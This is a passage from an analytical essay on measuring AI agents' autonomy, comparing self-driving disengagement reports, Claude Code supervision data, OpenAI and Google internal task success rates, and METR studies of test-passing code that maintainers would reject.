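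The same model can also get a different result if it repeats a judged test later. More than half of the GDPval tasks involve research, which often depends on live websites. Brand and Burnham also found that about 5% of the tasks assume a date that has since passed. One task is to analyse the energy market in the first half of 2025 as if that period were still in the future, which is easier for a model that can look up what happened.

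The choice of professional matters as much as the choice of judge. METR's baseliners failed almost half of their longer tasks, but the professionals in these two benchmarks never fail, because reviewers checked their work before it became the standard. Freelancers who sell a sample of past work are also likely to offer one that went well. And since the professionals supplied the briefs, they knew exactly what each one meant, while the agent had only the text and the files. The human work is therefore stronger than a client could expect from a freelancer hired at random.

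Evaluators could measure this advantage by giving the same briefs to a second group of professionals and having judges compare their work with the original in the same way. An agent's score of 41.3% would be 59% of the human rate if the second group matched the original in 70% of projects, and 43% if they matched it in 95%.

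## Counting human interventions: self-driving cars and coding agents

The agents in GDPval and the Remote Labor Index work alone, and judges see only the result. In ordinary use, a person often watches an agent and steps in when something goes wrong. Counting these interventions is another way to measure an agent's ability to do the work by itself. The longest public record of this kind comes from self-driving cars in California.

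### What companies had to report

From 2014, California required companies that tested self-driving cars on its public roads to report disengagements. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement as switching off the autonomous mode because the technology had failed, or because safety required the driver to take over immediately. Each year, companies had to report the type of road, the cause and who started each disengagement (the software, a remote operator, a passenger or the safety driver, who watches the road from behind the wheel). They also had to report how many miles each car had driven autonomously each month.

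These figures give a simple rate:

miles per disengagement = autonomous miles ÷ disengagements.

The campaign group Consumer Watchdog calculated miles per disengagement for the company Nuro, whose cars drove 157,561 miles in 2025 with 244 disengagements, or 646 miles for each one. In 2024, they drove 210,544 miles with 103 disengagements, or 2,044 miles for each one. Nuro's cars may have become worse, but the company may also have moved to harder roads or told its drivers to take over sooner. We can't tell which from the rate alone.

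### Why the figures could not rank companies

In 2019, the Chinese company Baidu reported six disengagements in 108,300 miles, or one every 18,050 miles. That put it ahead of Waymo, Google's sister company, according to TechNode's *Disengagements and the race for self-driving supremacy* (2020). A year earlier, Baidu had reported one every 205 miles.

Six disengagements are too few to estimate the rate precisely. If disengagements happen independently, six in 108,300 miles is compatible with a true rate between one every 8,300 miles and one every 49,000. That range includes the rate of one every 11,017 miles that Waymo (2019) reported for 2018.

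The rate also depends on where the cars drive, as the South China Morning Post's *Did Baidu really do better than Google’s Waymo in California’s self-driving report?* points out. Suppose two companies each drive 100,000 miles in identical cars, which need a takeover every 10,000 miles on motorways and every 1,000 miles in cities. One company does 90% of its driving on motorways and records 19 disengagements, or one every 5,263 miles. The other does 90% in cities and records 91, or one every 1,099 miles, which makes its cars look almost five times worse.

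A change of definition can have a far larger effect. Between April 2017 and June 2018, Apple's test cars drove 24,604 miles, with 40,198 takeovers by drivers and 36,359 disengagements by the software, a combined rate of about three per mile. From July 2018, Apple reported only "important disengagements", those that might have led to a safety-related event or a traffic violation. It had 28 of these in 56,135 miles, or one every 2,005 miles, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Self-Driving Car Performance May Not Be So Bad After All* (2019). Apple's figure improved more than 6,000-fold when the definition changed, so better software can't explain much of the improvement.

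The earlier count mostly reflected Apple's instructions to its drivers. AppleInsider's *Apple's self-driving vehicles disengage frequently by design, reveals letter to DMV* describes a letter in which Apple explained that drivers had to take over whenever the car met something beyond its proven abilities, such as a construction zone or an approaching emergency vehicle. A company with cautious drivers therefore records more disengagements than one with the same software and bolder drivers. The first company could lower its count by telling drivers to wait longer before taking over, but this would make the tests more dangerous.

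Waymo published its disengagement rate approvingly in early 2019. A year later, after Baidu had overtaken it, Waymo wrote that the metric gave no relevant insight into what its system could do. The objection is sound despite its timing. Kyle Vogt, the founder of Waymo's rival Cruise, had made a similar objection a month earlier, even though Cruise's miles per disengagement had risen by 134% in 2019, as Claims Journal's *California Releases Autonomous Mileage Reports Car Makers Love to Hate* (2020) reports.

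California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which collects the reports, does not intend them for comparing companies either. The reports also leave out driving on private roads, in other states, or under a deployment permit instead of a testing permit, according to the DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026). A company's most mature service can therefore be missing from its record.

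### What California requires now

The California DMV first planned to improve the reports. Its April 2025 proposal, set out in the *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025), would have required companies to report every month in standard categories and to include takeovers that a later simulation showed to be unnecessary.

The California DMV dropped disengagement reports after comments from companies and others, explaining in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The document describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, even a routine or precautionary one, although the rule's text covered only failures and takeovers required for safety. Companies could hardly have been expected to apply the rule uniformly if the regulator's own description differed from the text.

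The California DMV announced the new rules in April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The rules replace the single count with several. The DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires four monthly reports on test cars, starting 120 days after the rules take effect.

| Report | What companies record |
|---|---|
| System failures | Takeovers by a safety driver because a malfunction kept the system from driving reliably |
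| Immobilisations | Driverless cars that get stuck and need a person to move them |
| Hard braking | Drops in speed of at least 3 metres per second, with deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, where the speed limit is 35 miles per hour or more |
| Distance | Autonomous miles, with separate totals for tests with and without a safety driver |

Companies must also report collisions and police notices of traffic violations. Hard braking is the clearest of these measures, because a car's instruments can record it without anyone deciding whether it was important. Someone still has to decide that the system malfunctioned before a system failure can be counted. Both counts will vary with the roads a company chooses.

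Much human help remains uncounted. When a driverless car can't decide how to proceed, a remote assistant can advise it without steering. In 2026, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often this happens, and all seven refused to say, according to its report *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Remote assistants can also make mistakes, and in one case a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after an assistant gave it incorrect information.

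### How people supervise Claude Code

Anthropic's 2026 study of autonomy in use applied this kind of counting to AI agents. It uses Claude Code sessions, which Anthropic can follow from start to finish, and 998,481 tool calls by agents that customers built on its models. A tool call is a single action, such as running a program or sending a message. The tool calls cover more kinds of work than the sessions do, but Anthropic can't tell which ones belong to the same task.

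The typical stretch of uninterrupted work in Claude Code stayed under a minute, but the longest stretches grew. In October 2025, one in a thousand lasted longer than about 25 minutes. By January 2026 that threshold had passed 45 minutes, and it then fell somewhat while the number of users doubled. The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models appeared, so Anthropic thinks that growing trust and more ambitious tasks contributed to it. Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. The smooth rise fits that conclusion, but it would look much the same if users had moved to longer-running jobs.

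At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action by default, but users could switch on automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops. The interruption rate was nearly double for experienced users, though the difference was four percentage points, and The Decoder describes them as not intervening much more often.

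The two trends are compatible because approving and interrupting are alternative ways to supervise. Suppose a job takes 30 actions and the agent gets one wrong. A new user checks all 30 requests and refuses the bad one, so there is nothing left to interrupt. An experienced user lets the agent run, sees the mistake and interrupts once. Counting only interruptions suggests that the agent needed more help from the experienced user, even though that user made one decision and the new user made 30.

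Other explanations may contribute. Experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, and some of the rise in automatic approval may come from people discovering the setting. The groups may also have differed from the start. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the study in February averaged about five a day. Later approval rates will be hard to compare with these because, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an automated check has replaced user approval of each action as the default for most plans.

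Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the most difficult tasks doubled. Together, these figures are better evidence of progress than either alone, because we would not expect better results if people had merely stopped paying attention. But the intervention figure covers all sessions, while the success figure covers only the hardest tasks, and Claude itself judged which sessions had succeeded.

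### Questions, permissions and corrections

Human input doesn't always indicate a fault in the agent. Claude sorted 500,000 interruptions by cause, and the most common, at 32%, was that users wanted to correct Claude or supply missing technical context. Another 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. But in 14% of cases, users had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves, and in 5% they had changed the requirements. At least 19% of interruptions are therefore weak evidence of the agent's ability.

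Claude Code also stops to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. In a sample of its stops, 35% offered the user a choice between approaches, 13% asked about a vague or incomplete request and 12% asked for missing passwords or other access. If an evaluator counts each answer as an intervention, an agent that guesses will score better than one that asks, even if its guesses are often wrong. If the evaluator ignores the answers, an agent can rely on a person for every difficult decision and still count as autonomous.

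### One log, three autonomy rates

Suppose the web shop gives an agent ten tasks and logs everything its developer does to help.

| Task | Developer's action | Minutes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Update prices | None | 0 | Correct |
| 2. Repair a broken link | None | 0 | Correct |
| 3. Resize product photos | None | 0 | Correct |
| 4. Change the delivery charges | None | 0 | Wrong, but nobody noticed |
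| 5. Send the newsletter | Gave permission to send it | 1 | Correct |
| 6. Refund an order | Gave permission to pay | 1 | Correct |
| 7. Write a sales report | Answered a question about dates | 3 | Correct |
| 8. Connect a payment service | Supplied a missing password | 5 | Correct |
| 9. Speed up the search page | Corrected a wrong approach | 10 | Correct |
| 10. Move the stock records | Took over and finished the job | 100 | Correct |

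If a task counts as autonomous only when the developer did nothing, the rate is 40% (tasks 1 to 4). If the developer may grant permissions but not correct, redirect, unblock or take over from the agent, the rate is 60% (tasks 1 to 6). If only a takeover counts against the agent, it is 90% (tasks 1 to 9). OpenAI's intervention figures for its research tasks also depend on which interventions are counted.

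The log contains four interventions by the middle definition, in tasks 7 to 10. Suppose the agent worked for five hours and took 400 actions. That makes 0.4 interventions per task, 0.8 per hour and one per 100 actions. The last two rates can change even if the developer gives exactly the same help. A model that did the same work in half the time would have 1.6 interventions per hour, and an agent that split each action into two smaller ones would have one intervention per 200 actions.

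Rates per action can even point the opposite way from rates per task. In Anthropic's data, people were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. If a simple task took five calls and a complex one took 100, people would be involved in about four calls on the simple task and 67 on the complex one. (Both percentages are upper limits, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.)

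A plain count also treats all interventions alike. The takeover in task 10 was one of four interventions but took 100 of the developer's 120 minutes. Weighting by time would correct this and suit a shop that wants to know how much work the agent saves, but not one that worries about harm, since refusing a refund to the wrong customer takes a minute and could prevent a costly mistake. Apple's "important disengagements" were a crude weighting by danger that counted everything below a threshold as zero.

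The shop has correct results for nine tasks, but the agent produced only eight of them, because the developer took over task 10. Counting that task as a success credits the agent with 100 minutes of human work, while leaving out the takeover hides the fact that the developer could save the job. Evaluators can avoid both problems by reporting a success rate of 80% without a takeover and 90% with one.

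Task 4 counts as autonomous under all three definitions because nobody noticed the wrong delivery charges. If it did not count, the rates would be 30%, 50% and 80%. A supervisor who never checks an agent's work will never intervene, so a falling count can mean that the agent has improved or that the supervisor is paying less attention. Evaluators can tell the difference only by checking a sample of the tasks in which nobody intervened.

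Agents can't be relied on to report when something has gone wrong. Wang and colleagues had an AI model examine 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or a checking tool flagged a problem in only 31% of all the runs.

Driverless cars have the same problem because they have no safety driver to take over. In November 2026, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. A count of safety-driver takeovers would not have included any of these errors.

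Programmers can run an agent's code to see whether it works, but Anthropic notes that checking the result may take considerable effort in fields such as law, medicine and finance. People in those fields may intervene less because they miss more of the agent's mistakes.

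## Success on everyday research tasks inside OpenAI and Google

Most published success rates come from tasks that evaluators wrote or collected for a test. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* reported success rates for work that the company's research staff had given to AI agents, grouped by how long each task would take a person. Google DeepMind published a similar chart about its own staff in October, and OpenAI released a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, on 18 November. These figures let people outside the companies compare time horizons from benchmarks with agents' results in ordinary work.

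### How OpenAI scored its staff's tasks

The September figures come from sessions of staff using coding agents. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects, and its data cover most of their use of agents. An AI agent classified each task as a success, a failure or uncertain. OpenAI included only tasks whose actual outcome it could determine. For example, a request to start a training run would qualify if the records showed whether the run had started. OpenAI left out the uncertain cases and any point on its chart with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

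Leaving out the uncertain cases could change the success rate a lot. Suppose the classifier finds a clear outcome for 60 of 100 tasks and counts 27 of them as successes, a rate of 45%. The true rate could be anywhere from 27%, if the other 40 tasks all failed, to 67%, if they all succeeded. OpenAI's September report doesn't give the share of uncertain cases. Tasks with a clear outcome may also suit agents better than the rest, since METR has found that models are weaker at work that depends on judgement.

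The human times are also estimates, which OpenAI used as a rough measure of difficulty and to sort the tasks into groups by length. OpenAI does not say in the September report whether the estimates refer to its own researchers or to skilled outsiders, and it reports no test of the estimates or the classifier against people's judgements. It acknowledges that measures of this kind are hard to develop and validate.

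### The rise from March to October

The November report covers a longer period, and success rates rose in both groups of tasks for which OpenAI highlights figures.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

By October, agents succeeded more often on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March. But the rates varied widely with the kind of work. In the next table, the highest rate is roughly 50 percentage points or more above each of the two lowest. Three of the five rates come from OpenAI's summary. The other two, for technical questions and building environments, come from the Russian technology site ixbt.com's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

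| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

Grouping tasks into broader categories hides some of this variation. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, success rates from August to October were 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

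Because the rates differ so much, the overall rate can rise even if the agents don't improve. If a group of tasks consists only of monitoring and of writing code for running models, and monitoring makes up 10% of the group, the overall success rate is 30%. If monitoring's share grows to 40%, the overall rate rises to 47%, although agents do no better at either kind of work. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026), OpenAI warns that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the rise.

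OpenAI's September data give some support for this. Monitoring and technical help, the two kinds of agent work with the highest success rates in the table, stood out for their growth between January and August. However, OpenAI measured that growth by the amount of text the agents produced and did not separate it by task length, so the mix of two-to-four-hour tasks may have changed less.

The success rate can also hide progress, because researchers choose which tasks to delegate. A researcher who sees an agent handle routine three-hour jobs may start giving it difficult three-hour jobs. If the tasks became harder as fast as the agents improved, the success rate would stay the same. Running several agents at once has a similar effect, because a researcher loses little by giving one of them a task it will probably fail. By mid-October, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running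 at least four agents at the same time.

METR avoids this problem by giving every model the same tasks, at least within one version of its task set. OpenAI's figures cover the tasks that people chose to give agents each month, so they are better evidence of how well agents performed in use than of how fast the models improved.

### Tasks that needed a person's help

In the September report, a task could count as a success even if a person had helped. OpenAI found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had involved at least one intervention. It concluded that agents still needed considerable steering, especially on complex work.

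The November figures most likely do not count tasks that people helped with as successes. OpenAI writes that agents complete the tasks "on their own" and calls the rates for each kind of work autonomous success rates, which TechRadar takes to mean that nobody intervened. This wording is strong evidence, but OpenAI does not define it in its summary of the findings. If the 35% success rate for four-to-eight-hour tasks did include tasks that people helped with, and people still helped with more than half of the successes, the rate without help would be below 18%.

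As with safety drivers, the rate of unaided success depends on how readily people step in. Researchers watching four agents probably interrupt each one less often, so the rate can rise even if the agents are no better.

The September and November series therefore shouldn't be joined. Naam also notes in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that OpenAI updated its methodology in November. The rise from 23% to 46% is a fairer comparison because both figures come from the November report.

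In September, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition allows for supervision and sets no minimum success rate, so it is compatible with agents failing most half-day tasks when they work alone.

### Google's figures

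Google released a chart with its Gemini 4 Argon model that, like OpenAI's, relates success to task length. By Naam's reading, agents at Google succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes. The chart covers a single period, so it gives no growth rate.

Other figures from Google suggest that staff use AI widely but supervise it. AI wrote more than 75% of Google DeepMind's production code, according to ixbt.com's *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). But staff delegated only 11.9% of pull requests (proposals to add a change to a shared program) entirely to an agent in September, up from 7.5% in April. People still had to edit the remaining 88%. Argon solved only about half of the tasks in an internal Google DeepMind test.

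Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the model's safety report, concludes that some parts of AI research are becoming automated but that the research is not accelerating significantly from end to end.

### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

Naam argues that these data contradict the best-known charts of AI progress. He puts the 80% horizon for work inside OpenAI at 16 minutes, after adjusting upward for vague or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. He calculates that, for models of similar general ability, METR's chart would predict nearly nine hours for OpenAI (33 times as long as its horizon) and just over six hours for Google (41 times as long). The original *AI 2027* scenario, a 2025 forecast by the AI Futures Project, was off by a factor of more than 100.

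Naam thinks this is because benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks that a program can score, while real work is messier. Lee had made a similar point in April. Tasks at work are often connected to other tasks, their goals may change, and people can disagree about whether the result is good. Naam does not accuse the forecasters of bad faith, and he acknowledges that the AI Futures Project had warned that benchmark times might differ from real ones.

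Naam extrapolated his predictions from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, using a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points. An error in the rule would change the gap between his predictions and the two companies' figures, but it can't explain most of it. The longest 80% horizon he cites from METR's own measurements, four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, is still 15 times the OpenAI figure and 27 times the Google one. Extrapolation therefore accounts for a factor of about two in the OpenAI comparison.

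### Half the gap at 50%

The gap is much smaller at a 50% success rate. A rough estimate comes from fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's October success rates of 46% and 35%, assuming typical task lengths of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours for the two groups (the geometric means of their limits). The fitted curve has a slope of about 0.66 and reaches 50% at 2 hours and 13 minutes and 80% at about 16 minutes. The 16-minute figure matches Naam's partly by luck, since his includes an adjustment and this one extends the curve to tasks far shorter than those in the data.

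| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks at OpenAI, October 2026 | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview on METR's tasks | 16 hours | 4 hours |
| Extrapolation from the benchmarks | about 35 hours | nearly 9 hours |
| Gap between OpenAI and METR's measurement | 7 times | 15 times |
| Gap between OpenAI and the extrapolation | 16 times | 33 times |

The 35-hour figure is based on the assumption that the extrapolated horizons have the same four-to-one ratio as Mythos Preview's. It falls within the 30 to 40 hours that Benjamin Todd extrapolated for the most powerful available models.

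Agents' time horizons are shorter on OpenAI's tasks than the benchmarks would suggest, at both 50% and 80% success. The gap is twice as large at 80%, because success at OpenAI falls more gradually as tasks get longer. Short tasks account for a larger share of the failures at OpenAI than of those on METR's tasks.

### What a few impossible requests do to an 80% horizon

Impossible requests could produce this pattern. METR checks its tasks and removes or repairs faulty ones, but a researcher may ask an agent for something that can't be done or leave out a detail it needs. The next table combines Mythos Preview's horizons on METR's tasks with the assumption that a fixed share of tasks at every length is impossible.

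| Share of impossible tasks | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 hours | 4 hours |
| 10% | 12 hours 48 minutes | 2 hours |
| 15% | 11 hours 12 minutes | 1 hour |
| 20% | 9 hours 36 minutes | none |

If 20% of tasks are impossible, the agent has no 80% horizon, but its 50% horizon falls by only 40%. So an agent could have a very short 80% horizon in an office where people often write careless requests, even if it is no less capable there than on the benchmark.

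Naam's adjustment is meant to remove this effect, and he reports that uncertainty about its size does not change his overall conclusions much. The 80% horizon is still very sensitive to it. In the example, if 15% of the tasks were impossible but an evaluator believed that only 10% were, they would correct the one-hour horizon by a factor of two instead of four. Naam adjusted only the OpenAI figure, so the difference between 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google may not reflect a real difference between the companies' agents.

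METR measures its horizon on tasks whose instructions contain what the agent needs, so a fair comparison with it has to exclude defective requests. It is reasonable to keep them when measuring how often a company gets usable work from its agents, because noticing an impossible request or asking about a vague one is part of the job.

### Whose sixteen minutes

The estimates at OpenAI and Google may also describe how long a job takes the companies' own experts, whereas Kwa and colleagues timed newcomers. The same job would then count as much longer on Kwa and colleagues' scale. Naam accepts that this could explain a difference of up to tenfold, but stresses that the gaps he found are larger.

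Dividing by ten, however, shrinks the 33-fold gap at 80% to about threefold, and the 15-fold gap with METR's measurement to 1.5-fold. At 50%, the gap with the extrapolation is about 1.6-fold and the gap with METR's measurement disappears. Dividing by five, the lowest factor METR found when it compared contractors with the maintainers of its own code, would still leave the extrapolations three to seven times too long.

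It isn't certain that either factor applies, because OpenAI's September report refers only to the time "a human" would take. An AI classifier might well base its estimate on a typical programmer rather than on someone who had worked with the code for years. OpenAI could settle much of the question by asking a sample of researchers how long the tasks they delegated would have taken them, then paying skilled outsiders to do some of the same tasks.

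Errors in the estimates of human time would distort the results even if the estimates were right on average. If the classifier puts some ten-hour jobs among the ten-minute ones, agents will seem to fail at easy work, and the 80% horizon will be too short. Some ten-minute jobs will also end up among the ten-hour ones, making long work look easier than it is. Both errors flatten the curve, which is the pattern seen in the comparison at 50% and 80%. The flatter curve at OpenAI could therefore come from messy work, bad requests or bad time estimates, and the published rates are not enough to separate these causes.

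### Is the gap growing?

Naam also argues that the horizon in real work is falling further behind the forecasts. Between June and October, the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew far more slowly than the METR trend or *AI 2027* would predict. This slower growth matters more for forecasts than the size of the gap. A factor of 33 is only about five doublings, which would take less than two years if the horizon doubled every 131 days, as METR found for models released since 2023. If the horizon in real work doubles much more slowly, the delay could be many years.

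Growth in the 50% horizon looks much faster. The March rates of 23% and 13% imply a 50% horizon of about 51 minutes, compared with 2 hours and 13 minutes in October. That is a doubling roughly every five months, close to METR's pace. The same curves show little growth in the 80% horizon, from 13 minutes in March to 16 in October.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6 times |
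| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

The growth in the 80% horizon is very uncertain. OpenAI rounds its rates to whole percentages, and rounding alone could put the 80% horizon anywhere from 9 to 17 minutes in March and from 13 to 21 minutes in October. The 50% horizon more than doubled whatever the unrounded rates were. Both results depend on which tasks researchers delegated, and a shift towards monitoring could have produced part of the growth.

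Naam's slower trend is therefore more about how reliably agents complete short tasks than about the longest tasks they can sometimes finish. That reliability matters most when nobody checks the results, and TechRadar reports that work at OpenAI that looks finished can need substantial correction.

### Faster research with agents that often fail

Low rates of unaided success do not rule out a large effect on research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, describes METR's November assessment of Anthropic, which found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval roughly 1.3 to 3 times). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with the research, but Naam mentions an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs appear to explain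 much of it. Naam also criticises Anthropic for not publishing success rates as OpenAI does, without which outsiders cannot tell whether its agents fail short tasks as often as OpenAI's.

Google's own index of Gemini's abilities rose about 30% faster after 1 April 2026 than before, but the difference was not statistically significant.

These measures track progress that people and agents make together, while Naam's horizons measure what agents can reliably finish alone. According to Infobae's account of the November report, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers surveyed said they would rather work with the latest internal model than with a mid-career human engineer and a model from 2024.

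## From test suites to open-ended work

Messy work is one possible reason agents do worse on everyday research tasks inside AI companies than benchmarks suggest. METR has examined this possibility by rating the messiness of its own tasks, by asking people to judge code that had passed automatic tests, and by timing developers who worked with and without AI. A few experiments have gone further by using open-world tasks, in which nobody fixes the course of the work or the criterion for success in advance.

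### What the test suite leaves out

Kwa and colleagues list five systematic differences between their tasks and real work, most of which Witkin quotes in his criticism of the time horizon. A program scores every task, so answers have a fixed form and little depends on judgement. The agent never has to cooperate or compete with other agents. Few tasks require it to use a resource sparingly, and few penalise a mistake. The environment rarely changes unless the agent changes it.

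In a test, the agent repairing the web shop's delivery charge works on a private copy of the program and can break it repeatedly without harm. On the live site, another developer may be editing the checkout at the same time, orders keep arriving, and a bad attempt overcharges real customers. A careful person might need only a few extra minutes there, so the human time for the task would barely change, even though the agent has several new ways to fail.

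Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks for messiness, giving one point for each of 16 features a task had, such as a limited resource, a novel problem or a changing environment. Among tasks of the same length, each extra point lowered the models' average success rate by roughly 8%. In the failed runs the researchers read, agents seemed to struggle where they got no clear feedback or had to look for information themselves.

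The average messiness score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. The models improved about as fast on the messier tasks as on the cleaner ones, with no sign of a plateau, but none of the tasks was messy enough to test whether the same holds for work like writing a research paper.

### Code that passes its tests but isn't ready to use

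Automatic scoring is the easiest of these differences to study, because people can judge the same work that a program has scored. METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes such a comparison on 18 issues from two large open-source projects. The issues had taken the projects' developers between 20 minutes and four hours, with an average of 1.3 hours. One required a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting an emoji, which can consist of several characters.

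An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted each issue. It had a working copy of the project but could not see the tests the human developer had written for the original solution. It passed those tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's curve predicts about 43% for tasks of this length if the model has a time horizon of one hour and a slope of 1, so the issues were not unusually hard for their length when scored by tests.

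METR's researchers then examined one attempt at each of 15 issues and asked whether the project could accept it without substantial extra work. None was good enough, including the four that had passed every test.

| Fault | Attempts that failed the tests (11) | Attempts that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
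| Formatting or similar errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

Faults outside the main function were about as common in both groups, so passing the tests was a poor guide to the rest of the work. But four attempts is a very small sample. Even if reviewers would accept a third of all solutions that pass their tests, they would reject all four about 20% of the time.

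METR estimated that a person would need an average of 42 minutes to make one of the 15 solutions acceptable, and 26 minutes for one that had passed the tests. The 26 minutes is about a third of the time the original developers had taken. Both figures are rough guesses by people who had not written the original code, and they exclude the time a developer spends instructing the agent.

Many of the faults might also be easy to prevent. METR used a basic scaffold and thinks that better instructions, with good examples from the project, could help close the gap. Both projects have hundreds of contributors and strict rules on documentation and testing, which a small company's program may not need.

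### What the maintainers rejected

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) covers more code and uses better-qualified judges. (Merging a PR, or pull request, into main means adding it to the official version of the program.) Four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 pull requests by agents, about 90% of which had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified. The agents used five models released between June 2024 and September 2025, and the sample covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues.

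The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI model had written each pull request. METR asked them to apply their usual standards but to overlook missing tests, because it had not set the agents up to write proper ones.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human solutions, all of which the projects had accepted at the time, and would have accepted only 68% of them. On average, they rated these solutions as about 90% of the way to acceptable, so the rejections were often over details on which maintainers differ. An agent as good as the original developers would therefore score about 68%, so METR divides every agent's acceptance rate by that figure.

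| | Passed the tests | Accepted by maintainers | Acceptance as a share of the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human solutions | 100% | 68% | 100% |
| Agents, average of five models | 56% | 21% | about 31% |

The maintainers would have accepted about 37% of the agents' solutions that passed the tests (21 ÷ 56), compared with 68% of the human solutions. After adjusting for the share of human solutions they rejected, nearly half of the agents' passing solutions were not good enough for the projects.

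The 68% comes from only 47 human solutions, so the true rate could easily be 55% or 81%. The agents' adjusted acceptance rate, among solutions that passed the tests, could then be anywhere from 46% to 68%. The human solutions also had an advantage, because they were finished versions that had already been through review, while the agents had one attempt and no feedback. Some maintainers may also have recognised the human solutions. METR therefore does not present the result as a limit on what agents can do.

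The maintainers gave a main reason for most rejections. Some solutions passed the tests but did not fix the problem. Others fixed it but broke something else, were too long, or ignored the project's conventions. The reasons varied by model. Claude Opus 4 was hardly more likely than Claude 3.7 Sonnet to produce an acceptable solution, but more of its failures were due only to code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly on code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than Anthropic's models.

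The gap persisted when METR applied a more lenient standard, so fussiness over details doesn't explain it. Under this standard, a solution passed if the maintainer considered it more than 80% of the way to acceptable. About 85% of the human solutions passed, but the agents' scores were still roughly half their scores on the automatic tests.

Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that developers write the tests in a pull request to check one specific change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works equally well. This seems to have been rare in METR's sample. Maintainers reviewed 31 solutions to 27 issues that had failed the tests, and found a wrongly rejected solution for only one issue.

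The results are less severe than those from 2025, when METR found none of the solutions acceptable. The human solutions in the maintainers' study changed about 17 lines of code on average, compared with more than 500 in the earlier study, and reviewers have more to object to in a longer change. The earlier reviewers also counted missing tests as a fault, which alone ruled out all four solutions that had passed.

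### Developers with and without AI

A solution that needs 26 minutes of repair could still save time on a 1.3-hour job. METR ran a randomised trial in early 2025 to test whether AI tools saved time in practice. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 issues in projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each issue. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed. They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

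The 18 issues in METR's comparison of scoring methods came from this trial. METR suspects that the work needed to make AI code acceptable partly explains why the developers were slower, even though the models of the time could handle many hour-long tasks in its tests. The developers were also unusually hard to help, because they already knew the code that an agent had to learn from scratch.

METR began a larger follow-up in late 2025, with some of the original developers and many new ones.

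| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trial in early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Follow-up, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Follow-up, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both intervals in the follow-up include zero effect. METR also thinks the figures understate the benefit, because many developers kept tasks out of the trial that they did not want to do without AI. If AI helps most with those tasks, the trial measures its effect only on tasks where it helps less.

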